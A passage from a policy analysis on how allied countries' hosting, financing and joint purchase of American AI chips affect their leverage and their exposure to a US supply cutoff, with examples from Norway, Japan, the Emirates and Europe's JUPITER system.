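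Europe's procedures are another weakness. Farrell and Newman found that the EU could not use SWIFT as the United States did because its financial regulation was too fragmented. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that, without a cohesive policy, Europe also has less bargaining power in chips than ASML's position suggests. The EU adopted a law against economic coercion in 2023, but investigating a case and getting member states to agree can take about six months, whereas the Fable 5 order lasted 18 days.

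### Hosting, financing and joint purchase

The test gives a different result for each of the three arrangements that allies already use.

| Arrangement | What the ally would lose in a break | What the American side would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Tax and jobs at the site, plus any American services its people use | Computing capacity in the host country and money invested there |
| Financing | Money already invested in the United States | Future payments, but not the finished plants |
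| Joint purchase | New chips, parts and updates, so the loss grows slowly | Future chip sales |

Hosting by itself adds little to a country's dependence. Norwegian hospitals that use Microsoft's services would lose them if relations broke down, whether the chips were in Narvik or Ireland. The site gives Microsoft something to lose in Norway, which makes the relationship slightly more balanced. But Microsoft's 82,000 chips there would use power equal to only about half a percent of the 30 gigawatts of AI compute that the world had at the start of 2026, and the company could move much of the work elsewhere. Nscale is British and a Norwegian state agency is one of the lenders, so part of the financial loss would fall outside the United States. Several host countries acting together could do more damage, if they were willing to lose the investment.

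An ally that finances projects in the United States loses leverage as it pays out the money. Before Japan pays for a power plant, the United States has a reason to keep Japan satisfied. Afterwards the plant is in Ohio or Texas, and Japan depends on American managers for the return on its investment. Washington still stands to lose the unpaid part of the $550 billion, so Japan's position is strongest early on, and smaller payments would preserve it for longer. The Emirates got a more balanced deal by linking their investment to chip exports, though Washington still decides on the export licenses.

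Joint purchase does the most to limit the damage from a sudden cutoff in supply. If American suppliers stopped dealing with Germany, JUPITER would keep running for years, with fewer working chips and older software. The purchases would give Europe little leverage, because even the $40 billion of chips it has promised to buy equals only about three weeks of compute spending by the biggest American technology companies. But Europe would have time to respond. A country whose own machines still work can wait for a six-month procedure against coercion, which would be too slow to help a hospital that lost its only model overnight.
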